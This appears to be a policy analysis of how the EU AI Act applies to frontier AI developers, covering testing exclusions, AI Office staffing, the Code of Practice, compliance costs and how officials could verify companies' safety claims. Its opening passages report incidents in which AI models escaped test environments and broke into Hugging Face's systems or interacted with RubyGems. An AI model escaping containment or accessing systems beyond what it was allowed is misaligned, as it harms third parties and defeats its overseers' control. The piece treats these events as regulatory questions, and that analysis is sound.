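In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is the main test of whether the Act applies to models still under development.

Several passages in the Act favour OpenAI. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the definition of a GPAI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* concludes that the Act generally does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights.

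The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must meet their duties from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. The notification rule supports this view because it can apply months before release. But a provider could argue that one explicit duty before release does not override a general exclusion for testing.

Through an exception in Article 2, the Act does cover testing in real-world conditions. But it defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and it is hard to describe a model that escaped by accident and attacked a real company that way.

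Which rules apply depends largely on which model was involved. Stan (2026) writes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the models was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion for testing before release would not cover OpenAI's further tests of it, and the company's ordinary duties to assess and reduce risk would apply.

It is harder to argue that the Act covers models a company never releases, but Lawfare's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* argues that it may. The article quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

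*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read Article 2 as covering models a company uses internally, and tests them against the exclusions for research and for activity before release. The argument is most useful for a model already in use. If Rowan's developer keeps a stronger model in-house that writes most of the code for its commercial chatbot, that model is no longer just being tested, and the company might be unable to run its product without it. The model in the Hugging Face incident was undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation, so the exclusion for testing fits it much better.

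The duty to report incidents raises the same problem. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident. Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. But according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The Commission evidently thinks the duty can cover accidents during testing.

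Even if the Court of Justice agreed, the AI Office's strongest measures would not suit a model that was never on sale, since there is nothing to withdraw or recall. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggests checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code and clarifying which safeguards regulators could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

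Bloomberg's sources describe a narrower case the Commission could bring against a company for failing to assess risk during internal research. This approach is the most promising if the model was later released or was already on the market. The Commission could ask what the company knew before the test and which precautions it took, without having to show that the test itself was unlawful. If a research model never leaves the company and has no part in its products, the provider still has the stronger argument under the text.

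### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Stan reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites the New York Times as reporting that the AI safety unit had about 40 by late September. Pour Demain, one of the civil society groups behind the open letter on AI safety, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise GPAI models by 2030.

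A rough calculation shows what 40 people can do. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes three people 20 working days for each of the Code's four compulsory risks:

3 × 20 × 4 = 240 working days

That is slightly more than one person's working year of about 220 days. If ten of the 40 worked only on evaluations, they could evaluate about nine models a year. The others would have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and answer the replies to more than 30 requests. Nine evaluations would cover one model from each leading developer, but not every major release.

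Members of the European Parliament disagree about what is wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources or technical expertise. Axel Voss, a German member from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, has said that the Commission's methods are unsuited to such fast changes and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

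A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The spokesperson was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, so the statement addresses whether new safeguards are needed but not the complaints about staff.

The Commission has also brought in outside experts. The Scientific Panel's 60 members support the AI Office and the national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the office on testing and evaluation. Outside experts can carry out some of the evaluations, which would ease the shortage of specialists. Officials would still have to choose which models to examine, defend the findings against the provider's lawyers and decide what the provider must change.

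## Are the duties workable for the developers of the most capable models?

Governments disagreed about whether such duties were workable before the duties existed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models. Their joint paper supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

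France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks come from how people apply AI rather than from the technology itself, and they objected to untested norms. The Paypers' *France, Germany and Italy agree on AI regulation* reports that they would still have required developers to write model cards, which give details about a model. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reports that there would have been no penalties at first. European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha had pressed for light rules. Critics replied that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises.

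The agreement of December 2023 gave Parliament binding duties backed by fines. It also gave the three governments a voluntary code of practice, so developers can meet those duties either by following the code or by taking their own measures.

The argument then moved to the contents of the code. In March 2025, several of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, asking for a "clear, concrete and strong" code and urging her to reject any draft that fell short (Benifei and Artigas, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*).

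### Who signed the Code

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba |

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Kaplan also said the Code would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them.

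OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign. In an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), it described the Code as workable and based on the industry's best practices. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought his company would probably sign too and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. OpenAI and Meta could both be right, since a code can follow what companies already do and still exceed the law's requirements.

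Signing also has practical advantages. Christoph explains that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The pressure to sign is real, but Meta's refusal is good evidence that a large company can resist it.

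In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code. By September the list had fallen to 21, with eight companies gone and one added. None of the eight, which include Lawise, Accexible and Virtuo Turing, is a leading developer. The list does not include reasons for the changes. The eight firms may have found the Code too demanding, or they may have realised that they do not provide a general-purpose model.

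Meta's absence matters more now than it did in 2025. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, although it published no benchmark results. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's EU documentation duties depend on whether it publishes the model's weights, which it has not decided. That is true only if the model does not pose systemic risk, because the open-source exemption excludes the most capable models. If Muse Wonder is as good as Meta says, Meta probably owes the full documentation whether or not it publishes the weights.

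### Legal uncertainty

Kaplan's claim has some basis, because the Code goes further than the Act on outside testing, which risks to analyse and who manages them.

But refusing to sign the Code leaves Meta with less certainty about how to comply, though more freedom. Article 55 requires Meta to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. A signatory can at least show that it followed a measure in the Code, while Meta has to design its own method and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate. The European Commission makes the same argument for signing, and has set up a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently.

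The Code is not always clear either. The European Commission needed a report, published in October 2026, to explain the rules on responsibility for risk inside a company. Developers that had to appoint people in 2025 did not have this guidance.

Some larger questions also remain open, such as whether a company must report an accident involving a model it never releases. Meta's complaint about uncertainty is therefore fair, but it is a better argument for more guidance than for staying out of the Code.

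### Costs for large and small developers

The Commission's 2021 cost estimates cover high-risk systems and don't include the duties for models, which legislators added later. Kaplan warned of damage to European companies but did not quantify it.

Writing the documents is probably a small part of the cost. The safety frameworks published by twelve companies average about nine pages each. A Model Report will be longer, but most of the expense is in the tests, safeguards and security it describes.

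Suppose that complying with the safety rules takes 30 people at €250,000 each, plus €2.5 million a year for outside evaluators and computing:

30 × €250,000 + €2,500,000 = €10 million

Rowan's developer, with a turnover of €40 billion, would spend 0.025% of it on compliance, while a start-up with a turnover of €50 million would spend 20%. A start-up might manage with fewer people, but it cannot shrink the team in proportion to its turnover, because testing a model for cyber offence takes about the same amount of work whoever made it.

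On chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, Rowan's training takes 25 million chip-hours. At €2 an hour, that is €50 million, so a year of compliance, at €10 million, would cost a fifth as much as the training. A model that only just reaches the 10^25 threshold needs about 7 million chip-hours, or €14 million, and the same compliance would cost more than 70% as much as its training. These figures are invented, but any fixed compliance cost is larger relative to a smaller training cost. As computing gets cheaper, the rules will apply to companies that can afford to train such a model but struggle to pay for the safety work.

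Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as the experts advising the Joint Research Centre recommended, would help those companies. The Code also lets smaller firms use a simpler management structure, and it requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. This last concession mainly helps companies that have already taken a model through the full process.

Most European AI companies do not face these costs. According to the European Commission, the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. A software firm that builds its hiring tool on someone else's model does not have to write a Model Report. Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which wanted light rules in 2023, have signed the code.

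European chief executives also complained that they needed more time. The AI Office partly agreed, acknowledging that signatories might need time to put some measures in place, such as those for cybersecurity, according to the European Commission. This concession is sensible for equipment and building work, but less convincing for a company about to release a model that others would want to steal.

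### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about competitors seeing what they file. A Model Report can reveal how a company tests its models, where its safeguards fail and what it plans to build in the next six months.

Much of the other material is already public. OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe what a model can do and which risks the company tested for. It also publishes a document on how its models should behave. Requiring developers to send the AI Office similar information does not expose a secret. The rest, which covers training methods and security, is sensitive, and companies guard it closely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, could not grade how well developers protect their models' weights because developers rarely disclose enough.

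For that remainder, developers have to rely on the confidentiality rules in Article 78 and on the AI Office's own security. These protect secrets better against publication by the Commission than against theft from it.

### Delayed releases in Europe

The Code does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval, so any delay comes from the work itself, most likely from outside testing. Suppose Rowan's developer spends 20 business days on a public call for evaluators, then gives them 20 more for the tests. If the developer opens the call after the model is finished, release is delayed by eight weeks. If it makes the call during training, the delay falls to four weeks, and there may be no delay if the evaluators work alongside the developer's own testers.

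A company could still release a model in the United States first and finish its European paperwork later. The delay would harm Europeans, particularly if the model could help them find flaws in their software before criminals did.

It is difficult to tell whether the AI Act is responsible for a late or missing release, because data protection law, competition law and other governments may also play a part. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive. OpenAI's Sol later faced similar restrictions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports both cases, neither of which was related to EU documentation requirements.

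A fair test would be to compare the European and American release dates of the same models before and after August 2025, and to ask the companies to explain each gap. It should also count the features left out in Europe, because a company can release a model there on time but disable part of it.

### What companies already do

If the Code mostly describes existing practice, as OpenAI suggested, its requirements should be easy to find in the companies' own safety frameworks. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, graded the 12 frameworks that companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than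 phrases such as "we may consider".

The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each of the 65 criteria would score 54% overall, three times the median.

The typical developer could improve a great deal by copying its competitors. But even the industry's best practices combined met little more than half of the standard the researchers took from other industries.

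Several of the weakest areas are ones in which the Code makes demands.

| What the Code asks for | What SaferAI found in the frameworks |
|---|---|
| A search for risks beyond the four compulsory ones | No company scored above 10% on finding new kinds of risk |
| Measurable risk tiers and a reasoned limit on risk | Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept |
| Someone to monitor risk, such as a chief risk officer | The median score was 0%; Anthropic scored 75% |
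| Someone to check the process, such as an internal auditor | Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% |
| A record of each change to the Framework and the reason for it | Some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification |

The Code therefore required more than most companies had promised in public. The management requirements look the most workable, partly because appointing an auditor is much easier than inventing a test for an unknown risk. Good examples of risk governance also exist, though few companies had followed them. The companies' best practices combined scored 75%, while the median score was 20%.

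These scores do not measure compliance with the Code. SaferAI wrote its criteria for another purpose, though some resemble the Code's provisions. It graded what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company could score well with a badly designed process, or poorly because it never described its careful work. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

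The 2026 grades come from the Future of Life Institute. It collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, and seven outside experts gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew. The experts chose how to weight the indicators. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. The table compares the two sets of grades for safety frameworks only.

| Company | Position on the Code | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
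|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Signed | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | Refused | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (Google) | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Signed | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Signed | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Signed one chapter | 16% | D |
| Mistral AI | Signed | No published framework | F |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | No published framework | F |

Whether a company signed the Code is a poor guide to the quality of its framework. Meta, which refused to sign, scored higher in 2025 than Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral signed the whole Code and got an F. It may have sent the AI Office a framework in confidence, or it may believe that none of its models poses systemic risk, but it had not published the framework it promised at the Seoul summit.

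The experts received their evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, so the grades cannot show the effect of fines. The approaching deadlines, however, seem to have had some effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the European and US deadlines approached. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, and Meta, despite its refusal, added provisions on loss of control. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers all four of the Code's compulsory risks. If developers can write the required policies within a year, they will find it hard to argue that this duty is impossible to meet.

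#### Where practice still falls short

Some of the Code's demands are hard to meet for scientific reasons. A developer would ideally estimate how much a model helps an attacker by running a human uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that no company had run such a trial for the flagship models they graded.

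The hospital attack example explains part of the reluctance. Criminal groups succeeded 2% of the time without Rowan and 5% with it. A trial would need nearly 600 teams on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual level of statistical significance. No developer could recruit that many teams of skilled hackers. A developer could instead test an easier step, such as finding one flaw, on which both groups succeed more often, but it would then have to guess how much that step matters in a real attack.

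Independent evaluation is the other large gap. The reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that some developers offered to pay the outsiders who tested their models. Christoph notes that few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. If every signatory tries to hire these people before every launch, some will not find anyone, and signatories could come to rely often on the Code's exception for that case. Training more evaluators would do more to make this duty workable than rewriting it would.

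### California's version

Developers also face similar rules outside Europe. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the public may see only a summary of a developer's framework.

The maximum EU fine for Rowan's developer is €1.2 billion. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, though it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. California's rule also gives companies a reason to commit to very little, because they can violate only the commitments they make, whereas under the EU rules a vague framework can itself be a violation.

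OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both the Californian and European laws. A company that has prepared a framework for California therefore has much of the European one, so the Code adds less work than its length suggests. Complying with both may still be awkward if the two authorities interpret similar words differently. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI asks for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and flexible enough to change with the technology, but does not ask for any particular duty to be removed.

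### Are the duties too easy to meet?

The opposite criticism is that a developer can meet its duties by saying the right things about itself. Three civil society groups made this argument in a November 2026 open letter to the European Council, the EU's heads of state and government. They were joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, who also graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. According to Uuk, they want the EU to verify companies' claims and, if the answers are inadequate, to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

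Companies' handling of their earlier promises gives the critics good evidence. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits for hacking, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if a model becomes too dangerous, some of them because competitors might not pause.

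Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the industry's voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The Code is meant to help replace that system, but it also relies on companies' own safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

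Late outside testing makes self-reporting even weaker. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so the company's own judgement was the main protection during that period.

Defenders of the Code can answer that, unlike the voluntary promises, it backs the provider's word with outside evaluators, samples from the tests and the threat of fines. For example, xAI could no longer remove a limit from its Framework without explaining the change to the AI Office.

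Some self-reporting is also unavoidable, because the developer knows its model best and officials cannot watch every test. Tax authorities rely on people to declare their income, but they audit some of the declarations. The AI Office has the power to audit some of the developers' reports in the same way, and the open letter is largely a demand that the Office build the capacity to do so.

#### How verification could work

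Officials can check a company's claim about how much computation it used for training against the chips, time and electricity used, as in the example of Linden's documentation. A company could falsify one of these figures fairly easily, but to deceive officials it would have to falsify all of them consistently. The method is weaker if the company spreads training over several data centres or rents chips from other firms, because officials would then need those firms' records too.

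To check test results, the AI Office could repeat a random selection. Suppose Rowan's Model Report contains 40 results and four of them are seriously wrong. If officials repeat eight, the chance that they pick at least one of the four is

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 61%

A company that faces those odds, and a fine if it misled officials, has a good reason to be accurate. If only one result is wrong, the chance of catching it falls to 20%, so officials should always repeat the results that the decision to release the model depends on and sample the rest at random.

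Developers can object that this gives more people access to models with few safeguards. To prevent theft, officials can work on the company's own computers, but they then depend on the company to give them the right model.

Another objection is that an honest company could fail the check because officials may have better tools. The AI Office would have to repeat the original test exactly before trying a stronger one, and treat only an unexplained difference between the original and repeated results as a sign of false reporting. This would be slow for a safety unit of about 40 people.

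Verification could also produce more paperwork and little safety. Christoph warns that the EU could get documents that satisfy a legal requirement but don't help anyone decide what to do about a dangerous model. If officials confirm that Rowan solved 54% of the hacking tasks, they have verified the company's figure, but not that the tasks were the right ones.

These objections are a reason to check a few important results thoroughly, not to skip checks altogether. Officials could start with the results that kept a model out of a higher risk tier. They can repeat only the tests they know about, so they would still depend on whistleblowers to learn of any that a company left out.
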